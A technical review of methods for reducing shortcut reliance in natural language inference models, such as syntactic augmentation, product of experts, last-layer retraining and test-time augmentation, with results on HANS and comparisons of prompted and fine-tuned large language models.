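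The ranking of the augmentation sets is less certain than the main result. With 405 examples, inversion scored 71% over 15 runs and the combined set scored 64% over five. Min and colleagues state that all the comparisons they discuss, including this one, are significant at the 1% level. A 7-point difference would be significant at that level only if the standard deviation across runs were below 5 points. Augmentation may have reduced the spread that much, but the paper plots the individual runs without giving standard deviations.

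Single runs are of little use here. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a 2026 paper on speech models, uses the rule that two single runs must differ by 2.77 SDs before the difference exceeds the variation between seeds. For the overlap pairs, 2.77 SDs is 33 points. The paper also recommends estimating the spread separately for each setting, since it can change considerably even within one series of experiments.

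Reporting the best run is even worse, because the best result improves with the number of attempts. If scores follow a normal curve with an SD of 12, the best of five plain BERT runs will average about 14 points above the mean through selection alone. Min and colleagues avoid this by marking medians in their plots and giving means in their tables. If about one run in eight falls into the cluster that ignores word order, five runs would include at least one such model 47% of the time. A median is less sensitive than a mean to an occasional run like this.

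### The choice of sentences

More seeds cannot correct for an unusual set of added sentences, and Min and colleagues drew each set only once. The variance of a method's mean score over *n* runs is then

Var(mean) = σ²(sentences) + σ²(seeds)/n

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If the choice of sentences contributed an SD of 6 points, for example, the mean of 15 runs would have a standard error of 6.8 points instead of the 3.1 from the seeds alone. Nobody has measured the actual SD from sentence choice for these sets.

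With 101 inverted sentences and the original premises, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs fell from 28% to 7%. That is close to the lowest score among the 100 plain runs, 5%, so bad luck with five seeds is an unlikely explanation. Adding so few examples may lower accuracy, as it sometimes did in the artificial number task, or those particular 101 sentences may have been misleading. Only one sample of sentences was tested, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations. The similar scores for 405 and 1,215 inverted sentences with transformed hypotheses are somewhat reassuring about that method, although both sets came from the same pool.

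Measuring this variation need not require more training. Fifteen runs, each on a different sample of 405 sentences, would take as long as 15 runs on one sample, and the spread in their results would reflect both the choice of sample and the random seed. Using five samples with three seeds each would also give a rough estimate of how much each source contributes.

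## How does targeted augmentation compare with other remedies?

Targeted augmentation requires someone to have already noticed the shortcut. Min and colleagues could make their inverted sentences only because McCoy and colleagues had identified the lexical overlap heuristic. Min and colleagues also needed a grammatical change that makes the heuristic fail and a program that could apply it. The alternatives differ mainly in how much people must know beforehand.

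| Remedy | What one needs beforehand | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted augmentation | The shortcut, and a way to write sentences that break it | Training data |
| Product of experts, learned-mixin | A model that uses only the shortcut | Training loss |
| Retraining on "forgettable" examples | A weak model that tends to rely on shortcuts | Which examples the model sees again |
| Human-written counterfactual data | People who can edit an example so that its label changes | Training data |
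| Last-layer retraining | A small data set in which the shortcut does not predict the label | Weights of the last layer |
| Automatic discovery | A shortcut that a short program can detect | Nothing by itself, since another remedy must follow |
| Counterfactual test-time augmentation | The shortcut, its possible values and a way to edit them | The input at test time |

### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

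MNLI already contains a few hundred pairs on which the overlap heuristic fails. *Product of experts* gives these pairs more weight in training without adding new ones. Geoffrey Hinton introduced the general technique in 2002, and several groups applied it to dataset shortcuts in 2019 and 2020.

One first trains a bias model that sees only the shortcut, for instance whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. The main model then trains in combination with it. If *p* is the main model's probability for each label and *b* is the bias model's, the combined probability is

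p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

In other words, one multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to 1. The loss uses p̂, but training updates only the main model. At test time, one drops the bias model and uses *p* alone.

Suppose there are only two labels, and the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 whenever all the words match. The main model still gives each label 0.5. The table shows the results for two pairs with complete overlap. The "push" is the size of the gradient on the correct label's score, which equals 1 minus that label's probability.

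| Correct label | Combined probability of that label | Loss | Push on the main model | Push in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Non-entailment | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The counterexample now moves the main model nine times as strongly as the pair that fits the heuristic. If 90 of 100 overlap pairs are entailments, the total pushes towards and against "entailment" cancel out (90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9), whereas in ordinary training they would be 45 and 5. Learning the heuristic therefore doesn't lower the main model's loss on these pairs. The model can lower it only by using features that separate the 90 from the 10.

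Product of experts reweights training examples, so it can only amplify counterexamples that the training data already contain. When Tu and colleagues removed the high-overlap non-entailment pairs from MNLI, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Reweighting could not have helped much in that case, but adding inverted sentences would have supplied new counterexamples.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's 2019 refinement, *learned-mixin*, lets the influence of the bias model vary from example to example:

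p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The main model computes the non-negative weight g(x) from its internal vector for the pair. A weight of 0 gives ordinary training, and a weight of 1 gives product of experts. In the example above, a weight of 0.5 would lower the combined probability of entailment from 0.9 to 0.75. Training could drive the weight to zero, which would remove the bias model's effect, so a common variant adds a penalty when the weighted bias term is nearly equal for all labels.

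The strength of this penalty is hard to choose. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) applied learned-mixin to question answering in *Think Twice* and found that a strength of 0.4 suited their bias model, far below the 2.0 used in the original work. Training also took about 3.5 times as long to converge as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Learning from a weak model's failures

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues train the model for a second round on "forgettable" examples, which a bag-of-words model never learned or later forgot. This method requires no description of the shortcut. A bag-of-words model can do little except match words, so many of the examples it fails on contradict the overlap heuristic.

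This works only if the failures come mostly from the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava tested a related method, *Just Train Twice*, which uses the errors of an ordinary model instead of a deliberately weak one. They trained BERT on MNLI, collected the training pairs it misclassified, and trained again with more weight on those pairs. BERT then rejected 34.2% of false overlap inferences, up from 9.5%, but its accuracy on SNLI fell from 80.1% to 75.4%. RoBERTa's score on HANS fell from 74.5% to 72.5%. A stronger model makes fewer shortcut errors, so a larger share of its mistakes come from pairs that are difficult for other reasons. Giving those pairs more weight does not correct the shortcut.

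### Scores on HANS

Min and colleagues compared their augmentation sets with published results for three of these methods.

| Method | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on MNLI alone | 57% |
| Inverted sentences (101 to 1,215) | 60–63% |
| Inverted and passive sentences combined (405) | 65% |
| Product of experts | 67% |
| Learned-mixin | 69% |
| Forgettable examples | 74% |

They call the figures not directly comparable because the last three methods change the training procedure, while augmentation changes only the data.

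Differences between baselines are another reason for caution. Plain BERT-base has scored 52%, 57% and 63% on HANS in different experiments, a wider range than the gap between the combined set and learned-mixin. In the experiment with the bag-of-words model, forgettable examples raised BERT's score by 7.6 points, to 70.5%. (The 74% in the table probably refers to another version of the method.) The combined set raised the score by 8 points over its own baseline.

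An overall score also does not show which errors a method corrected. Ravuru and Srivastava report results for each heuristic separately, so they can be compared more closely with the 2020 experiment. Their bias model used nine surface features, including three measures of word overlap. They also tried a version of product of experts that gives extra weight to rare combinations of feature and label. The table gives percentages, and the acceptance rates for 2026 are calculated from the other figures.

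| Experiment | Training | HANS overall | True inferences accepted | False overlap inferences rejected | False subsequence inferences rejected | False constituent inferences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MNLI alone | 57 | 98 | 28 | 5 | 13 |
| 2020 | 1,215 inverted sentences added | 62 | 86 | 73 | 23 | 18 |
| 2020 | 405 combined sentences added | 65 | 95 | 64 | 13 | 26 |
| 2026 | MNLI alone | 52 | 99 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
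| 2026 | Product of experts | 64 | 95 | 54 | 15 | 29 |
| 2026 | Product of experts with extra weights | 65 | 93 | 55 | 19 | 35 |

Product of experts and the combined set give almost the same results. Both correct about half of the overlap errors, leave most of the subsequence and constituent errors, and reject a few more true inferences than plain BERT. Product of experts gained more, 11 points compared with 8, because it started from a weaker baseline. It also lowered MNLI accuracy by about a point, while augmentation left it unchanged.

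Chance could easily explain the remaining differences, since the 54% for product of experts is the mean of three runs that scored 51%, 75% and 37%. A fair comparison would apply both methods to BERT with the same random seeds and training program. One could also combine the two methods, since augmentation changes the data and product of experts changes the loss.

### Counterexamples written by people

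People can write many kinds of counterexample without knowing which shortcut a model uses, whereas a rule like inversion produces one kind. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct. The workers had to keep the text coherent and change no more than necessary. Models trained on both the originals and the revisions relied less on spurious cues when tested on data of the same kind.

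In 2020, Huang, Liu and Bowman compared models trained on the augmented SNLI data with models trained on a similar number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The models trained on augmented data generalized no better to other data and were sometimes less robust on challenge examples. This comparison matters because the money spent on editing could instead pay for new ordinary examples.

Joshi and He proposed an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). A minimal edit changes one feature and leaves the rest the same, so the unchanged features appear equally often with both labels across the original and its revision. A model can therefore learn to ignore them even if they are valid evidence. Suppose a worker makes a favourable film review unfavourable by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", but leaves in the sentence "I have already watched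 it twice". The model learns that such adjectives matter, but also that the sentence about rewatching does not.

Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. If workers usually create contradictions by inserting "not", the new data will link negation to contradiction even more closely than the old data did. Joshi and He conclude that the edits are not diverse enough.

The same explanation fits the 2020 inversion experiment, which used a single kind of edit. The inverted sentences included no examples in which the nouns change places and the inference remains valid, and BERT became worse at valid passives, which follow this pattern.

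### Retraining only the last layer

According to the missed connection hypothesis, BERT already represents the relevant grammar but has not learned to use it for inference. Research on image classifiers has led to a similar idea. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that networks often learn the features a task requires, but that the last layer gives too much weight to the shortcut.

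One of their tests used pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matched the type of bird. *Worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background, was 73.8%. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey at test time raised it to 93.7%. For a second network, trained only on pictures with matching backgrounds, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds well, but misleading backgrounds overrode the birds' features in their predictions.

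*Deep feature reweighting* replaces only the network's last layer. Researchers collect a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group, run them through the frozen network, and fit a new last layer to the resulting vectors by logistic regression. This takes little computing time, but sorting the examples into groups requires knowing the shortcut.

The approach has limits even for images. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images that joined an easy picture to a hard one, with both predicting the label. When the two agreed in every training example, the network relied entirely on the easy picture. A new last layer could still recover the hard picture if it showed a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, but did so poorly if it showed a car or a truck. When the pictures disagreed in 1% of the training examples, recovery worked well for all three kinds of hard picture. A few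 counterexamples during training can therefore affect both which features a network learns and how it weights them.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied last-layer retraining to BERT on MNLI. The shortcut they studied was the link between negation words in the hypothesis and the label "contradiction", and they divided the examples into six groups, one for each label with and without negation. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 67.5% to 72.6%. *Group DRO*, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst, reached 73.5%, and retraining the last layer afterwards brought no further improvement. They conclude that such methods mostly improve how features are weighted and add little to the features themselves.

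They also fitted a last layer to BERT before any training on MNLI. Worst-group accuracy was 37.4%, close to the 33% expected by chance, compared with 73.8% after MNLI training. For the bird pictures, it was 88.2% before training on the task and 92.9% after. The pretrained image network therefore already had nearly everything it needed to recognise the birds, while BERT developed much of what it needed for inference during fine-tuning, at least in a form that a single layer can use. This is compatible with the missed connection hypothesis, which concerns grammatical structure, but it shows that a model can represent grammar and still lack many of the features it needs for inference.

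Last-layer retraining has not worked against the overlap heuristic. Ravuru and Srivastava used their nine surface features to form balanced groups from MNLI, then retrained BERT's last layer on those groups. HANS accuracy did not improve, and MNLI accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Following the original recipe more closely made the results unstable, with MNLI accuracies of 52%, 72% and 80% in three runs. Retraining the whole network on the balanced groups did somewhat better, raising the rejection rate for false overlap inferences from 10% to 27%. But last-layer retraining was the best method they tried for recognising toxic comments, where mentions of religion, race or sexuality are the shortcut. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72%.

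They suggest that the NLI shortcuts are spread across three labels in a way that a new last layer cannot correct. Their balanced groups may also have lacked the right examples. A natural MNLI pair counts as high-overlap if its sentences share more than half their words. A model can often recognise non-entailment in such pairs from a new word or a negation, so balancing them does not teach the last layer to use word order.

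Retraining the last layer on inverted sentences would test the missed connection hypothesis more directly. If BERT then classified both the true and the false inferences in HANS correctly, the information about subjects and objects must already have been in its final vector. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might be available only in earlier layers.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

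Ravuru and Srivastava's balanced groups and bias model came from UNMASK, an automated search that addresses the main limit of targeted augmentation. GPT-4o reads small batches of training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check of whether the sentences share more than half their words.

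GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MNLI pairs, and the system reduced these to 172 distinct, working ones. It then looked for patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, confirmed the associations in another, and kept the ten top-ranked patterns. Finally, it checked whether the trained model uses each pattern, with the same editing test that showed BERT's use of word overlap. Nine of the ten passed this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One run of the language models costs about $10.

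Pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis are very often contradictions. This pattern had the strongest statistical association, and the behavioural test removed it. The edits did not show that either model relies on the pattern, but the evidence is thin because only 27 edited pairs were available.

It is uncertain how much the search itself contributes to the repair. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried product of experts with simpler sets of features, in one run each. With ten individual words that correlate with the labels, BERT rejected 40% of the false overlap inferences. With the features from UNMASK, it rejected 51% in the run with the same seed, and 75% and 37% in the other two runs.

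A bias model that sees only individual words cannot detect overlap between two sentences, so it is surprising that this one seems to have produced most of the gain over plain BERT's 10%. Product of experts may therefore help partly by shifting emphasis to difficult examples in general. One run cannot establish this, but it is a reason not to credit the whole improvement to knowledge of the overlap heuristic.

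MNLI is also an easy place to look for shortcuts, because researchers had written about its overlap and negation patterns for years and GPT-4o was probably trained on some of those papers. Finding these patterns again does not show that the system can find an unknown one. The toxic comments are a somewhat better test. The search there found patterns covering six of the eight groups of people that the dataset's creators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". It also found three patterns they had not marked, including frequent use of "you".

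UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a short program can detect, not ones such as a topic or a style of writing. It also does not write counterexamples, so someone using targeted augmentation would still have to work out what kind of sentence breaks the pattern. For example, knowing that models rely on shared words does not by itself suggest swapping the subject and object.

### Removing the shortcut at test time

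All of these remedies require training, but a user who cannot retrain a model can still change its inputs. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) edits the shortcut in each test example and averages the model's answers over the edited versions.

One of their tasks was to decide from a biography whether a person is an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. An editing model writes one version of the biography about a man and one about a woman. The classifier scores both, and the final prediction is

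f(x) = Σₛ wₛ M(τ(x, s))

Here τ(x, s) is the text *x* with the shortcut set to the value *s*, M is the classifier's probability, and the weights wₛ sum to 1. If the weights are fixed and the edits change nothing else, the person's original gender cannot affect the result.

Suppose that 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. Under the paper's assumptions, gender shifts the log-odds of "paralegal" by a constant, log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, upwards for a woman and downwards for a man. If the rest of a biography makes "paralegal" 80% likely, the classifier would give "paralegal" a probability of 99% in the version about a woman and 17% in the version about a man, for an average of 58%.

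The average understates confidence, but it ranks people correctly, because stronger evidence for "paralegal" raises both scores. Matton and colleagues prove this for any fixed weights. They also describe how to correct the confidence by weighting each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text. This weighting requires stronger assumptions, so the Select-CTTA procedure uses three checks on unlabelled test data to choose between those weights and equal ones.

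They fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a strong shortcut, then reversed the shortcut in the test data. In their other task, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so chance is 0.5.

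| Task | Fine-tuned to predict | No remedy | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | the text and the label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics | only the label | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | the text and the label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | only the label | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Test-time editing roughly matched or beat balanced training data in three of the four cases and was clearly behind in the fourth. It also lowers performance when the shortcut holds. On mathematics test data with the same pattern as the training data, the unrepaired model scored 0.961 and Select-CTTA scored 0.725.

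Matton and colleagues did not test the method on NLI, where it would be harder to apply. One can change a pronoun or delete an opinion without altering the evidence for the label, but reducing word overlap requires rewriting the sentence. That can change the correct label, as UNMASK's edits sometimes did.

The other, more basic difficulty is that averaging can remove the influence of a shortcut but cannot teach the model a distinction it does not already make. If BERT gives the same answer to "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer", it will probably still be unable to tell them apart after both are rewritten with synonyms. Added training examples can at least teach the distinction.

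### Better scores and less reliance

Researchers usually judge these remedies by accuracy on data from other sources. Mikula and colleagues tested whether higher accuracy there means that a model relies less on the shortcut. They examined seven surface features in the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. One was the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question, since models tend to choose answers close to such words.

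For each feature, they divided the test questions into those where the shortcut helps and those where it does not, and measured the gap in accuracy between the two groups. To avoid counting chance differences, they subtracted the upper end of the less accurate group's 95% interval from the lower end of the more accurate group's. They then trained BERT-base with three remedies and tested it on three other question-answering datasets.

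Learned-mixin reduced the gap most on average, but lowered the F1 score on the other datasets by 5.3 points. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Confidence regularization, which trains a model to be less certain on examples that are easy for a bias model, raised the score on those datasets by 2.3 points. Aiming it at the distance shortcut raised the score by 2.8 points but widened the gap by 1.1, which means the model relied more on that shortcut.

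This is likely because the datasets share shortcuts, so a model can do well on a new dataset by using the old shortcut. RoBERTa-large models trained on other question-answering datasets showed many of the same gaps as the SQuAD model, and the one trained on TriviaQA had larger gaps for every shortcut found in SQuAD. The exception was AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to defeat an existing model. Training on it reduced every gap that was larger than the gap among human readers, which supports collecting varied counterexamples from people.

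A model can close the gap by getting worse on the questions where the shortcut helps, so a smaller gap is not sufficient evidence of a repair either. Mikula and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the harder questions.

HANS avoids the problem of shared shortcuts because the heuristics fail on half of its examples by design. However, a model can rely less on word overlap in ordinary sentences and still make the errors HANS tests for, such as accepting "The actor saw the lawyer" as following from "The lawyer saw the actor". When Ravuru and Srivastava edited the shortcuts out of ordinary MNLI pairs, the edits had a 62% smaller effect on BERT's predictions after last-layer retraining and a 52% smaller effect after product of experts, but only product of experts improved the HANS score. Min and colleagues tested their augmented models only on MNLI and HANS, so their results do not show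 whether the added sentences also reduced BERT's use of overlap in ordinary text.

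## Do the findings hold for large generative language models?

A large generative model can do NLI without fine-tuning. In in-context learning, the prompt includes a few solved examples and the model answers the next one, with no change to its weights. BERT learned its overlap heuristic mainly from MNLI, so a prompted model may not share it. A prompted model's score also does not show how the same model would behave after fine-tuning.

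### Prompted models on HANS

In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) gave ten models prompts containing eight MNLI examples and tested each model on 600 HANS pairs. They also tried chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out a grammatical analysis before answering. The table gives the accuracies of seven of the models, in percent, and the discrimination (d′) calculated from them.

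| Model | True inferences accepted | False inferences rejected | d′ | The same three figures with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 82 | 1.1 | 99, 2, 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 81 | 2.3 | 97, 59, 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 91 | 1.9 | 97, 57, 2.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 2.2 | 97, 58, 2.1 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 2.3 | 99, 55, 2.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 94 | 68 | 2.0 | 98, 51, 2.1 |
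| CodeLlama (34B) | 89 | 69 | 1.7 | 68, 79, 1.3 |

Plain BERT has a d′ of about 1.0 on HANS overall, so most of these models were much better than BERT at distinguishing true inferences from false ones. Most were still biased towards answering "entailment" when the words in the hypothesis matched those in the premise. GPT-4 accepted 36% of the false inferences but rejected only 3% of the true ones.

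Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on false inferences in eight of the ten models, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that it can increase reliance on the heuristics. For text-davinci-002, PaLM and Llama 2, however, d′ stayed the same or rose slightly. These models became more likely to answer "entailment" but distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs at least as well as before. HANS cannot show whether this shift occurs only when words overlap, because the two sentences in every HANS pair share words.

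The same researchers also tested in-context learning on tasks where the prompt's examples fit two rules. One task was to turn a statement into a question. "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" has only one auxiliary verb, so it fits both a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary and a rule that moves the first one. The two rules gave different questions for the test sentences, such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the correct question begins with "Haven't". Models differed widely, and size did not explain the differences. Models pretrained on a lot of code followed the grammatical rule more often, but they had no clear advantage on HANS.

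GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS in a 2025 study by Min, Yang and Wein, both with no examples in the prompt and with five. In the original HANS study, crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its errors are not evidence that the much stronger models of 2026 make the same ones. High scores from newer models would also need careful interpretation, because HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in their pretraining text.

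### Prompt examples from other constructions

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a test of a 530-billion-parameter model on HANS with solved HANS examples in the prompt. The examples always came from different constructions than the test item, which limited the model's ability to score well by copying the answer to a similar item. Its accuracy was 51.6% with no examples, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with more. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed near 50% throughout.

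Part of this gain has little to do with grammar. The first two examples raised the combined probability the model gave to "True" and "False" from 70% to 100% and weakened its strong preference for one answer. A prompt with two entailment examples raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73%, although neither example shows when overlap misleads.

The researchers also published the model's accuracy on each construction with 32 examples in the prompt, after shifting its scores to offset its bias. The group averages below, in percent, are calculated from those figures.

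| HANS pairs | True inferences accepted | False inferences rejected | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 64 | 98 | 81 |
| – passive | 75 | 95 | 85 |
| – conjunction | 46 | 99 | 72 |
| Subsequence, all | 84 | 61 | 72 |
| Constituent, all | 76 | 70 | 73 |

The most interesting result is on passives, where BERT trained with inverted sentences averaged 40%, below chance, while the larger model got most of both kinds right. On conjunctions, the larger model rejected almost every false inference but also more than half of the true ones, such as inferring "The secretary called the president" from "The secretary and the lawyers called the president". Its high accuracy on the false overlap pairs therefore came partly from a strict threshold for accepting inferences, as it did for BERT.

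In the closest fine-tuning experiment, McCoy and colleagues withheld six HANS templates at a time, and BERT averaged 64% on the withheld templates. The prompted model averaged about 75% with roughly one example of each other construction, compared with a thousand for BERT. But the prompted model had nearly 5,000 times as many parameters, and when it was tested on the false version of a construction, its prompt could include the true version, whereas BERT's training data often included neither version.

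As in fine-tuning, an unseen construction was harder than a familiar one. When the Megatron-Turing prompts could include the tested construction, accuracy rose substantially with the number of examples. When that construction was excluded, most versions of the model did best with two examples and got worse with more, and only the version with the most pretraining kept improving. The researchers conclude that in-context learning does not automatically avoid overfitting to a narrow set of examples.

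### Prompting and fine-tuning on equal terms

Several researchers had concluded that in-context learning generalises better than fine-tuning, but they had compared very different models. Si and colleagues, for example, compared prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to a RoBERTa model about 500 times smaller. They also gave GPT-3 a few examples and RoBERTa the full training set.

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed these differences. They used seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text, and gave each method 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller NLI dataset. In fine-tuning, the models kept their word-prediction layer and learned to continue each pair with "Yes" or "No". The researchers repeated everything with ten sets of examples and tested the models on the lexical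 overlap part of HANS.

The table shows fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points. A fine-tuning run produces many checkpoints, and the researchers chose one either by its accuracy on the training task or by its accuracy on HANS.

| Model size | RTE, chosen on RTE | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen on MNLI | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
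| 2.7 billion | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

Fine-tuning was at least as good as prompting in almost every comparison between models of the same size. Comparing models of different sizes reproduces the earlier conclusion that prompting is better. After adaptation to RTE, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points, but it beat the fine-tuned model of its own size by only 2. Results were similar for Pythia, a second model family.

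Neither method made the models reliable. With MNLI examples in the prompt, the largest OPT model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 56.7% on HANS, with a best run of 72.3%. With QQP examples in the prompt, it averaged 49.8% on the scrambled questions of PAWS, far below the 71.8% a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". For GPT-3, Mosbach and colleagues quote a score of 73.7% from earlier work, only two points above that baseline.

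A small challenge set could also be used to select a checkpoint instead of to train the model, as long as the training run produces a good checkpoint. Selecting by accuracy on HANS requires labelled challenge examples, but in one experiment 50 were enough to identify the good checkpoints. Accuracy on those 50 correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full set.

### Llama 2 and its own synthetic data

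In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained a larger model on all 393,000 MNLI pairs rather than on sixteen examples. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to classify NLI pairs and another to write new ones, then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the new pairs. They expected this to strengthen the overlap heuristic, so that accuracy would rise on MNLI and fall on HANS.

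They found that pattern clearly for only one of six starting points, a classifier first trained on 20,000 MNLI pairs. The classifier trained on all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss didn't grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, adding original MNLI data raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding synthetic data did.

Their counts help explain the mild effect. Pairs with complete overlap made up 1.5% of the synthetic data, compared with 0.6% of MNLI, but the share of them labelled entailment was similar, at 92% compared with 90%. The synthetic data therefore contained about twice the proportion of counterexamples, meaning pairs with complete overlap that were not labelled entailment, though some of these labels may be wrong because nobody checked them.

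As a control, Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did. After training on this set, accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS examples where overlap does not imply entailment. This control, the reverse of targeted augmentation, shows that a model 60 times the size of BERT-base still adopts the heuristic if it predicts the labels strongly enough in the fine-tuning data.

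### Meaning graphs as input

One possible remedy for a model that ignores who did what to whom is to add that information to its input. Min, Yang and Wein tried this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that represents a sentence as a graph. Numbered links connect each verb to its participants, usually ARG0 for the doer and ARG1 for the person or thing affected. "The judge advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" therefore have the same nodes but different links.

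BERT-base did no better on HANS when the researchers fine-tuned it with these graphs. It scored 52% with text alone. With graphs alone, it scored 51% and answered "entailment" to 98.3% of the items. Adding graphs to the text reversed BERT's preference, so that it answered "non-entailment" to about 87% of the items, but did not teach it to distinguish the two labels. It scored 47% or 49% with this combination, depending on how the researchers encoded the graph.

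Min, Yang and Wein suggest that the model trained on graphs alone had learned a new overlap heuristic, though they did not test this directly. Two graphs with the same people and the same verb share most of their labels, so the model could match the labels and ignore the links between them, just as it matches words in text.

Adding graphs to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy on HANS from 82% to 87% but lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%. With graphs, it answered "no" 1,759 more times on HANS and 2,274 more times on MNLI. Together with the accuracies, these counts imply that over 80% of the extra "no" answers were right on HANS and over 80% were wrong on MNLI. The researchers think graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences. Such differences matter in HANS, but MNLI contains many entailments between differently worded sentences, such as "everything you're looking for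 is available" and "everything can be found".

### When fine-tuning teaches facts

Large models can also generalise narrowly from facts learned in fine-tuning. After training on a statement like "B's mother is A", a model may fail to answer who A's son is, even though it answers easily when the statement is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Many statements used invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", so the model could not know the answers from pretraining. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on the statements or put them in the prompt, then asked about reversals and other logical consequences.

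Models fine-tuned on descriptions of fictional celebrities reversed almost none of them correctly, while models given the descriptions in context were nearly perfect. The differences were smaller on the other datasets. When the facts belonged to a larger system of categories and properties, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because the models could infer the answer from other facts.

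This is consistent with the results of Mosbach and colleagues. They gave the model examples of a task and tested it on new sentence pairs that contained everything it needed. The questions in the 2025 experiments depended on facts from the training data, which the prompted model could read in its prompt but the fine-tuned model had to recall.

Lampinen and colleagues propose a form of data augmentation as a remedy. Before fine-tuning, a language model rewrites each sentence, including in reverse order, and, with the rest of the training set in its prompt, draws further conclusions from each document. Fine-tuning on the original data plus this generated text matched or beat in-context learning in many tests. Questions about a category that the training data mentioned only once remained hard for every method.

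Like syntactic augmentation, the method adds sentences with their parts rearranged, but the sentences it adds are true. A reversal of the "femp" sentence says that glon are less dangerous than femp, whereas the inverted MNLI sentences are false inferences. The researchers also included examples of reversals in the rewriting prompt, so for this test they had already told the model what kind of sentence to add. The conclusions drawn across documents are less targeted.

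### Shortcuts from pretraining

Pretraining itself can give a model shortcuts. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li et al., 2023) describes an *attestation bias*, a tendency to accept a hypothesis because it is familiar from training, whatever the premise. For example, "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", but a model may accept the inference because the purchase was mentioned in its training data.

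To test this, the researchers replaced the verb phrases in the premises of an NLI dataset with random ones. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. In a manual check, 9.6% of the new premises still entailed their hypotheses. The researchers also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to accept a false inference when it labeled the hypothesis true as when it did not. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B.

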